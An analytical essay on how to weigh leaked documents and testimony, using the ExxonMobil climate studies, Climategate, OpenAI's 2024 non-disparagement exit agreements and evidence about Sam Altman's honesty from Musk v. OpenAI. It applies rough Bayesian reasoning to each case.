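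Supran and Oreskes stressed in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that ExxonMobil had paid for the review and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. That is a reason to read the review sceptically, but it doesn't answer the point about the coders. A better answer is that they had published the quotations behind every classification, so anyone who thought they had misread a document could say which one. They said the company had not disputed any of them by 2020.

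Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published two further objections in the journal that published the original study. Inside Climate News, itself a party to the dispute, summarises them in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020). Swarup complained that the study covered only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" those. He also objected that before 1999 the advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal documents were mostly Exxon's, so the contradictions the study found were between two separate companies.

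Supran and Oreskes responded to the complaint about sampling by searching the New York Times archive. Their 2020 paper, *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, covers 1,448 advertorials, most of them unrelated to climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, 72% expressed doubt, down from 81% in the first study. This implies that only about half of the 13 newly found advertorials expressed doubt, so Swarup seems to have been right that the Greenpeace collection overrepresented it. Advertorials expressing doubt still outnumbered those acknowledging the science by 28 to 8. Over the full period from 1972 to 2009, the share expressing doubt was 51%.

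The objection about the two companies was also partly valid for the first study, but it fails for the years after the merger. Between 2000 and 2004, 12 of ExxonMobil's 16 advertorials that took a position expressed doubt. In 2004, for example, one of its scientists published a paper that treated human carbon dioxide emissions as a cause of changes in the climate, while an advertorial stressed the "debate over climate change". Mobil also knew about the science before the merger. Supran and Oreskes cite a 1983 Mobil report on estimates that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 3 to 6 °F (1.7 to 3.3 °C).

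### Scoring the company's forecasts

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science* in January 2023, depends much less on how a researcher interprets a sentence. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes looked for every temperature forecast in the company's available internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had helped to model 12 of the forecasts and had taken the other four from outside researchers.

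The study compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. It counted a forecast as accurate if the difference between the two was within the margin of error. By that test, 10 of the 16 forecasts (63%) were accurate, or 10 of 12 (83%) if each graph or table counts only once. The forecasts averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent scientists.

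A forecast with a wide enough margin of error is hard to prove wrong, so the researchers also calculated "skill scores". A score of 100% means a perfect match with what happened, and 0% means the forecast did no better than assuming no warming. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%. Forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientific understanding was not sufficient "to make reasonable predictions". By then, the company's scientists had been making reasonable predictions for almost twenty years. Raymond could not have known how accurate those predictions would be, so the study does not prove that he was lying. But the study makes it hard to defend the company's public statements by arguing that its scientists knew too little.

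### What "hide the decline" meant

The CRU archive contained more than 1,000 emails by over 160 authors, according to Inside Climate News' *Hacked Email Scientists Exonerated of Misconduct for a Third Time* (2010). In the most famous email, sent in November 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, told colleagues he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many people took this to mean that global temperatures were falling and scientists were covering it up.

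Jones was preparing a graph of the past thousand years for a World Meteorological Organization report. Thermometer records don't go back that far, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from evidence such as tree rings. One set of tree-ring data, compiled by Jones's colleague Keith Briffa, matched thermometer readings until about 1960. After that, the tree rings implied that temperatures were falling, although thermometers showed them rising. Jones left out the later tree-ring data and used thermometer readings instead. The "decline" was in the tree-ring estimates, and "trick" meant a clever method.

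Briffa and others had described the mismatch in the journal Nature in 1998, so the scientists had not kept it secret. But Jones had still hidden something, although much less than his critics supposed. People who saw only the graph could not tell that the tree rings had failed to track recent warming, and that failure is a reason to wonder how well they tracked earlier warm periods.

### What the inquiries found

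Three British inquiries followed in 2010. The first was by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which published *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). In a press release quoted in Hot Topic's *Jones and CRU exonerated by parliamentary inquiry*, the committee described "trick" and "hiding the decline" as colloquial terms used in private emails, and did not think they were part of a systematic attempt to mislead.

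The university set up the other two inquiries, a scientific panel under Lord Oxburgh and a longer review of the emails under Muir Russell, a former civil servant. Russell's team concluded that the scientists' "rigor and honesty" were "not in doubt", as the Associated Press (2010) reported. However, it called the 1999 graph misleading. It had no objection in principle to cutting off the tree-ring data or joining it to thermometer readings, but thought Jones should have told readers he had done so.

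The inquiries were more critical of how the unit treated people who asked for its data. The Russell review found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA's actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010) reports that the review also called the unit "unhelpful and defensive" in response to reasonable requests under freedom of information law. The MPs thought that Jones's refusal to share raw data and computer code was normal in climate science, but that the practice had to change, and they called on climate scientists to publish their raw data and detailed methods.

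A less famous email was arguably more serious than "hide the decline". In 2008, shortly after someone requested correspondence about an IPCC report under freedom of information law, Jones asked a colleague to delete emails about the report. In 2011, the committee of MPs complained that the Russell review had not fully investigated this.

Soon after the story broke, George Monbiot, a British columnist who campaigns for action on climate change, called for Jones to resign. In *Filth and Fury*, Monbiot (2010) decided that, on balance, he had been wrong and Jones should keep the job, "but only just". Monbiot still thought that Jones had said some very stupid things and might have broken the law.

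Some critics rejected the inquiries. In *Climategate Inquiries*, Montford argued that they were hurried and not independent enough, and that the Royal Society, which advised on the scientific panel, had let the unit suggest which of its papers the panel should read. The university did set up two of the three inquiries. These are fair reasons to put less weight on the general verdict that the scientists were honest, but they matter less for "hide the decline", because anyone can check the explanation of that phrase against Briffa's published data.

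### What a reader could have known on the first day

These two cases were chosen because they turned out differently, so they can't show how often a damaging reading of leaked documents proves correct. Once the outcomes are known, it is also easy to find a difference between the cases that seems to explain them. The comparison can suggest what to check in the next leak, but those suggestions would need to be tested on many more disclosures.

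Several features that might seem important would not have distinguished the two cases. Both sets of documents were genuine. The CRU archive was much larger than the set of internal Exxon documents, and "hide the decline" sounds more incriminating than most of what Exxon's scientists wrote, which was sober and technical. In both cases, the accused or their defenders complained about selective quotation. Innocent and guilty organisations both have reason to make that complaint, so it should hardly change anyone's mind on its own.

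The motives of the people behind a disclosure would not have shown whether the accusations were true either. Whoever released the CRU emails presumably wanted to embarrass the scientists. ExxonMobil complained that Rockefeller charities had funded both Inside Climate News and the 2017 study. They had, but the company's advertorials still contradicted its scientists' papers.

A longer quotation would have helped a little. Readers who saw only "hide the decline" had to guess what was declining. In the full sentence, Jones placed the decline in "Keith's" data. He wrote it a year after 1998, then the hottest year on record, so he was unlikely to be hiding a fall in global temperatures. The whole email had been online from the start, but many readers would still have needed someone to explain the tree-ring data.

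Short quotations can also be roughly fair. Supran and colleagues begin their 2023 study by quoting a 1979 Exxon memo about "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The memo presented these effects as part of the most widely held theory and warned of "great uncertainty" in climate models. The quotation makes Exxon's scientists sound more certain than they were, but it doesn't misrepresent what they thought was likely.

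Considering the status of the documents would have been more useful. Exxon's scientists wrote studies and briefings to tell managers what the company knew, and they explained their terms. Jones was writing informally to a few colleagues who already knew about the tree-ring problem. An outsider is much more likely to misunderstand that kind of message.

Comparing the words with what people had done would probably have helped most. On the day the Exxon documents appeared, anyone with access to a newspaper archive could have found advertorials that contradicted them. Anyone who looked up the tree-ring research in 2009 would have worried less about "hide the decline", because the supposed secret was already in print. The same check would have made other CRU emails, such as the request to delete emails, look worse, because the unit had been resisting requests for information.

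## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known that the company's exit paperwork threatened departing employees' shares. Four days later, the news site Vox published company documents containing the threat, including one that Altman had signed. Unlike the email about hiding the decline, the documents contained no shorthand between colleagues, but it is still hard to establish what Altman knew.

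### What leavers had to sign

In mid-May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned. Many people wondered why former employees said so little about the company. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) gave one reason. Piper, a Vox reporter, had seen an exit agreement that barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were probably worth millions of dollars for many of them.

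The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers consist of a short letter and a contract called a general release. The letter gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The contract contained these terms:

- The leaver's only payment for signing was to keep the shares they had already earned.
- The leaver could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This term had no end date.
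- The leaver had to keep the terms secret forever, except from immediate family and a lawyer, tax adviser or accountant.
- OpenAI could recover the shares if it proved that the leaver had broken the agreement.
- The contract became void if the leaver did not sign within seven days.

Departing employees gave up many legal claims against OpenAI, including whistleblowing claims. But they could still talk to government agencies, so the contract restricted warnings to the public much more than warnings to regulators.

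Vox published a second article by Piper on 22 May, with emails showing how OpenAI used these terms. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on a signature within seven days. A representative told a second departing employee, who wanted two more weeks, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity." An employment lawyer Piper consulted called threats to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

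Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". When another leaver refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events when a private company's staff can sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them.

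### Altman's reply and the signed documents

After Piper's first article, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources at the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, Altman repeated on social media that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. He acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs" and apologised for it, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

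Vox's second article included documents with the names of several executives:

| Document | Executives' names | Relevant term |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for Aestas, the holding company for staff shares, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancels a leaver's shares unless they sign a release within 60 days |
| Exit letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel | Tells the leaver about the 60-day condition |
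| General release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Forbids disparagement and requires secrecy |

Vox also obtained a message in which Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon took responsibility for the delay.

On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. CNBC (2024) reported that the company would also stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and remove them from its standard paperwork. OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of former staff.

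### Did Altman know?

Altman may have known about the threat, signed the agreement without reading it, or left the exit terms to subordinates. These explanations can overlap, since subordinates could have designed the terms with or without his knowledge. Whether he knew that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares is a separate question from whether he knew that staff were using this power to make them promise silence.

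Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Vox had been more careful, saying that they "complicate" the executives' claim. The relevant clause, section 7.5(c) of the agreement for Aestas, LLC (2023), cancels a leaver's shares unless they sign "a general release of claims", which normally means giving up the right to sue. The published pages of the agreement do not mention non-disparagement, but they let the company decide which form of release to accept. Someone who read the clause carefully would have known that leavers could lose their shares, but not necessarily that they had to promise silence to keep them.

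Altman's denial is ambiguous in the same way. If "this" meant the power to cancel shares, the denial was false unless he hadn't read or didn't remember a clause he had signed. If "this" meant how staff used that power, the signed agreement does not contradict him.

Altman's signature is weak evidence that he read the clause. It was on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives often sign long documents that their lawyers have prepared, so he would probably have signed whether or not he had read that page. The exit letter was short and stated the threat plainly, so it is harder to believe that nobody noticed it there.

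The emails to departing employees are better evidence that someone at OpenAI applied pressure deliberately. A company that had merely forgotten to remove an old clause would probably not have insisted on a seven-day deadline, or switched to a different threat when a lawyer became involved. But Vox could not establish who had authorised the second threat, so the emails hardly help to show whether Altman approved of the pressure or knew nothing about it.

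Other records could separate the explanations:

- A lawyer's summary of the clause, or Altman's comments on a draft, would show what he had read or heard before signing.
- If Altman approved any of the mutual agreements, he would have known that some leavers were promising silence.
- The date on which someone told him about the problem would also matter. If he learned of it in April and staff went on threatening leavers, ignorance would not explain the last few weeks.

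Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, but the company didn't answer directly. An innocent company might also avoid such a question on legal advice, so this shouldn't change the odds much.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a stronger accusation. He told the court that Altman "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Futurism reported that, at a staff meeting shortly before Vox published the documents, Altman had denied knowing about the clause. This was probably the 22 May meeting at which Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

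Markov's declaration is useful evidence that Altman made the denial, but much weaker evidence that the denial was a lie. The Decoder quotes Markov as introducing that conclusion with "This course of events led me to believe", so it seems to be an inference from documents that everyone else could read too. A reader who has already considered those documents should not count them again just because Markov found them convincing.

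Markov may have had a motive to criticize OpenAI, because he had moved to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. But he said that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, which could lose value if Musk won. That risk is a reason to think he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about what someone else knew. Witnesses at the trial of Musk's lawsuit later testified about Altman's honesty more generally.

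### Why contracts count for more than remarks

A contract affects what people can do even if the executive who signed it never thought about it, whereas an executive can make a private remark as a joke or in a bad mood, and nobody has to act on it. Lawyers also choose a contract's words carefully, because an opponent may one day dispute them in court.

A standard contract also shows repeated conduct. OpenAI used similar terms for many departures, so one manager's lapse can't explain them. The terms are less likely than a remark to have been cherry-picked, because a company has few standard exit agreements to choose from. Selection could still have affected which emails to departing employees Vox saw or quoted.

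Contracts can also mislead, because lawyers often reuse old forms and ask for more power than their client intends to use. OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's shares, if true, is a good answer to the charge that it took its employees' money. But it does little to rebut the charge that it silenced them, because people who signed out of fear gave OpenAI what it wanted without any cancellation.

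A summary of a contract can also leave out important conditions. Vox reported that the company could, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cancel the vested shares of any employee it dismissed. In the published pages of the Aestas, LLC agreement, that discretion applies only when the company removes a member on certain grounds. One is a good-faith judgement that the person's membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, which might cover a lot of criticism. Vox may have been describing another document, but the clause itself is better evidence of how much power OpenAI had.

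### Reading silence correctly

The exit terms also suppressed evidence about whether OpenAI kept its other promises. Former employees are among the few people who know whether a company rushed a safety test or ignored its results. Their silence is some evidence that the company is behaving well if they are free to speak, but much weaker evidence if complaining could cost them millions of dollars.

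Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a company will keep its safety promises. Suppose also that when former employees can speak freely, the chance that none of them criticises the company in a given year is 60% if it is trustworthy and 10% if it is not. A year of silence is then six times as likely if the company is trustworthy, which raises the reader's estimate from 60% to 90%.

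If nearly all the leavers have signed non-disparagement agreements, the chances of a silent year might be 95% and 85%. The ratio is then only about 1.1, so trust should rise to about 63%. A reader who wrongly assumed that the leavers were free to speak would have reached 90%, and should fall back to 63% on learning about the agreements, even before considering whether they are themselves a sign of bad character.

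The secrecy clause made this mistake likely, because former staff could not openly explain their silence. Even after OpenAI began releasing people, outsiders did not know who was free to criticize it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) proposed that former staff who were not bound say so publicly and that a spreadsheet track their answers. Few had confirmed their release by then, which the proposal took as a sign that OpenAI had not written to everyone. But some people may not have bothered to reply, and others may have had nothing to complain about or may still have been subject to ordinary confidentiality rules, so not every silence should be read as suppressed criticism.

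Criticism from someone who refuses such an agreement deserves extra weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it developed human-level AI, declined to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that. His refusal was therefore good evidence that he meant what he said, although it did not show that he was right about OpenAI.

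### The employees' letter and changes in the law

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that they believed in AI's benefits but saw serious risks, from greater inequality to the loss of control of AI systems and possibly human extinction. The signatories had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

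The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws helped them little, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California has since passed SB 53, a law that protects some AI employees who report safety risks. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify.

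Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with similar protections that would also cover contractors. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for Congress to pass Grassley's bill.

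These measures would help an employee who wants to warn the government about a dangerous model. They may do less for public knowledge, because the 2024 agreements already let people talk to government agencies. OpenAI's decision to stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms probably did more to help outsiders judge its promises. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. Under the old terms, signing it could have put their shares at risk.

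Employees can still have reasons to keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI was retaliating, but the firings may make other employees more cautious even if it wasn't.

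### What the episode implies about testing and release

Markov drew a very broad conclusion from the agreements, telling the court that OpenAI's charter, which promises to prioritise safety research and avoid a dangerous race, had been a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. He also cited the company's plan to become a fully for-profit business, which bears more directly on the charter than the exit terms do. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would remain the same.

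The exit terms did not break a promise to test a model or delay its release. A company could sincerely fear dangerous AI and still be ruthless about its reputation. The agreements are also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give way to a competitor, especially since the share-cancellation provision dated from 2019, three years before ChatGPT made the company famous.

The exit agreements are much more relevant to promises that depend on openness, such as reporting test results fully or listening to employees who raise concerns, than to a promise to withhold a dangerous model. A company that makes people agree to stay silent to keep their own shares has shown that it will go to some lengths to avoid criticism. For promises that depend on openness, a likelihood ratio of about 4 against the company seems reasonable, which would lower trust from 60% to 27%. For a promise to withhold a dangerous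 model, a ratio of about 1.5 seems more appropriate, which would lower trust from 60% to 50%. These ratios are judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the separate correction for misread silence.

OpenAI's quick reversal is only modest evidence of good character, because even an insincere company would probably have dropped the terms once they were widely reported. But the reversal also made it harder for OpenAI to silence former employees if it later broke a safety promise, because it had told them in writing that they could speak without losing their shares.

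## Greg Brockman's journal and the testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's exit agreements were standard contracts, so they showed what the company did repeatedly. In a private journal, by contrast, one person writes for nobody else, often while still making up their mind.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, kept a journal in 2017. Outsiders can read parts of it because Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Brockman in August 2024 and obtained it through discovery. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused the two men of shifting to making money without his knowledge. The case also produced sworn testimony about Altman's honesty. Most of this evidence is not about safety, so it takes some care to judge how much it bears on safety commitments.

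The journal entries come from a dispute about funding, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In 2017, the founders began to worry that donations would not pay for the research they had in mind. Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit company, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On 20 September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would "like to continue" with it.

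### Four lines and the words around them

On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote long notes about what he and Sutskever wanted. Musk's lawyers quoted several lines from the notes in a court filing. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI responded with a blog post, *The truth Elon left out*, that printed longer excerpts. The notes often mention a "b-corp", by which the founders meant a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

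| Quoted by Musk's lawyers | Nearby words in OpenAI's excerpt | Effect on the damaging reading |
|---|---|---|
| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" | Softens it |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | "right now we have these concerns" | Largely reverses it |
| "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight" | Leaves most of it |
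| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from [Musk]" | "definitely the best this meeting could have gone" | Softens it |

Musk's lawyers used the first line to show that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". The longer text shows a preference more than a plan. In the same notes, Sutskever calls his own preferences "not set in stone" and thinks he could be happy with a nonprofit. OpenAI also quotes a later passage that ranks the b-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. It is harder to tell whether the preference was secret. OpenAI claims that Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk and his staff about it, but the excerpt includes no such conversation.

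In context, the second line is better evidence that Brockman wanted to avoid a lie than that he told one, although it sounds like a confession when quoted alone. In the journal, he is explaining why he should not tell Musk that they are committed to the nonprofit, and he then drafts something more cautious to say. According to the judge's summary, his notes of what they told Musk that month are close to the draft: they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. The September assurances still leave some doubt, because Musk could fairly ask whether "like to continue" was meant to leave him believing something that Brockman was unwilling to state outright six weeks later.

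The third line remains damaging. Brockman was imagining a future fight, not describing a lie he had already told, but he wrote "correctly", which means he thought Musk's accusation would be fair. Musk's lawyers left off the end of the sentence, where Brockman says they still wanted the for-profit "just without him". Those words weaken Musk's claim that he objected to any for-profit, but they hardly make Brockman look more honest. OpenAI's excerpt then breaks off at a cut marked by bracketed dots. OpenAI had the full text and good reason to print anything helpful, so the missing lines are probably irrelevant, private or unhelpful to it.

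In the fourth line, Brockman condemns the act that Musk accuses him of. He wrote it after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone well because it left him and Sutskever with the goal of raising money for the nonprofit. At the trial, he testified that he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. OpenAI says its leaders did consider this. But the journal's next words are about converting to a b-corp without Musk, so the explanation covers only part of what Brockman wrote. He also gave it more than eight years later, as a defendant. The same article changes several of the journal's words inside quotation marks, which is a small reason to check the original.

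The clearest reversal of meaning in OpenAI's post concerns a quotation from Musk himself. His lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of the call they were quoting, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and takes the form of a b-corp or an ordinary company. He did want the nonprofit to survive "in some form", but the shortened quotation hides that he was helping to plan the change he later sued over. The judge's account of the background used the phrase in much the same way. A court ruling can therefore repeat a misleading quotation, especially where it summarises the dispute without deciding it.

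### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's post also leaves out parts of the journal. The judge quoted an entry from September 2017 in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another entry, written days after the November meeting under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and suggested that they might "flip to a for profit".

OpenAI's post includes neither entry and attributes the founders' interest in a for-profit to the cost of the mission. Brockman could have cared about both the mission and his own wealth, and "the billions" may have meant the company's income. But someone who read only the post would not know that he had asked himself how to become a billionaire while deciding on a charity's structure.

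The ruling is weaker evidence of fraud than it sounds. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, so she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. She let the fraud claim go to trial without deciding whether Brockman had committed fraud.

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, went further, saying the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The ruling should do little to change the mind of anyone who has read the notes, because a judge could easily have written the same sentence about an honest man torn between two plans.

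### The rule of completeness

Under the American courts' Federal Rule of Evidence 106 (Counsel Stack, *Rule 106*), if one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require the court to hear more of it, or a different statement, when judging the part alone would be unfair. Capra and Richter (2020) give the example of a murder defendant who admits buying the weapon but says he sold it months before the killing. Jurors who hear only about the purchase will naturally assume that he still owned the weapon when the victim died.

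The rule used to cover only written and recorded statements. An amendment in December 2023 extended it to spoken ones and made clear that the missing part is admissible even if it would otherwise be hearsay, as Crushendo's *FRE 106 Completeness Rule* explains. The other side can have the missing part read out immediately, without waiting for its own turn to present evidence. This is sensible if McGlone was right that people keep misreading a speaker even after seeing a quotation in context.

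The rule lets a party add only what fairness requires, not an entire archive, so it is practical for readers of news stories too. A reader can first state what the quotation is supposed to prove, then ask which passage the accused would insist on adding right after it. If that passage is public, the reader can check whether the claim still holds. If it isn't, the quotation deserves less weight. But if the accused has the full text and offers nothing more, helpful context is less likely to exist, although privacy or legal advice may also explain the silence.

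The right to add a different statement is an important part of the rule. For the line about a lie, OpenAI would insist on including the draft statement that follows it, and Musk could then insist on including the assurances from September. The reply should pass the same test as the accusation. OpenAI's post does well on the line about a lie but fails on motives, because fairness would require it to include the entries about money.

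### What the jury could not hear

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers also decided which reports about Altman the jurors could hear. She excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 because it was hearsay and none of its writers was due to testify. Musk's lawyers also could not use the parts of former board member Tasha McCauley's sworn testimony that quoted the article. They could use former board member Helen Toner's answers about an article in The Economist because she co-wrote it.

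The ruling also restricted OpenAI. A law firm had investigated Altman's dismissal, and the judge barred OpenAI's witnesses from saying that the company had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. Musk had tried to exclude evidence about xAI, his own AI company, but the judge ruled that his financial incentives and credibility were "directly at issue".

People who follow a case in the news usually see everything the jurors see and a lot that the jurors don't, but nobody has removed the second-hand information for them.

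### Altman and his accusers

The trial began in late April 2026, and Altman testified in May. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's answer as "I believe so", while The Mendocino Voice reports it as "I think so". The difference doesn't matter here, but it shows that reporters covering the same public testimony may not agree even on a three-word quotation.

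Altman then changed his answer to yes, Futurism reports. He told Molo that he had surely been untruthful at times in his life, but denied lying to advance his business interests. About his dismissal by the board, he said there had been "misunderstandings" and added, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Honest and dishonest executives would both say these things, so the denials should hardly change anyone's estimate of his honesty.

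Molo cited comments from eight witnesses that Altman had misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. The witnesses included Musk, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Molo also raised accusations by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. It is unclear from the WIRED article whether the Amodeis testified.

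The accusations were not all independent. Toner testified that one starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever bringing concerns to the board (Fortune, 2026). The board members also had their own dealings with Altman, and Toner described a "habit of putting words in other people's mouths" (The Ringer, 2026). But some of what they believed about Altman may have come from Sutskever, so adding his testimony to theirs could count some of the evidence twice.

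Five of these seven accusers run or helped to found competing AI companies: Musk, Sutskever, Murati and the two Amodeis. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, and may want to justify their decision to dismiss him. These interests are a reason to discount what the accusers said in 2026, but they do less to explain what some of them wrote earlier. In 2023, before Sutskever had a competing company to promote, he told the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", according to MEXC. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or feared that OpenAI would fall apart, since much of its staff was threatening to leave.

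Murati made the most important accusation for safety. She testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the usual safety procedures. Her account of the conversation is first-hand, and the lawyers could presumably confirm what they had advised. Altman might have misunderstood them, but if he did not, he said something false to get around a safety check. Most of the other testimony was about his character in general. For example, Murati answered "Not always" when asked whether she thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023.

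Other witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified, "I feel that he's been honest with me." Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest. Both work with Altman and have an interest in OpenAI's success. Their testimony is also compatible with the accusations, because someone who misleads some colleagues can be truthful with others.

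Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that Altman is generally honest with his colleagues, and that each accusation is twice as likely if he isn't. Eight independent accusations would have a combined likelihood ratio of 256 and lower the 60% to under 1%. It seems more reasonable to count about three as independent: one from Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI, which ended in 2020, one from Murati, and one from Sutskever and the board members together. The ratio is then 8, which lowers the 60% to about 16%, before accounting for Altman's defenders or the accusers' interests.

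Musk's lawyers also chose whom to quote from among everyone who had worked with Altman. That selection matters less than usual because a company has only a few co-founders, technology chiefs and board members, and it is presumably unusual for so many of them to call the same chief executive dishonest.

### The New Yorker investigation

Three weeks before the trial, the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an article of about 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Its sources include memos compiled by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters as finding "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" in the memos. They also wrote that neither set of documents contained a smoking gun.

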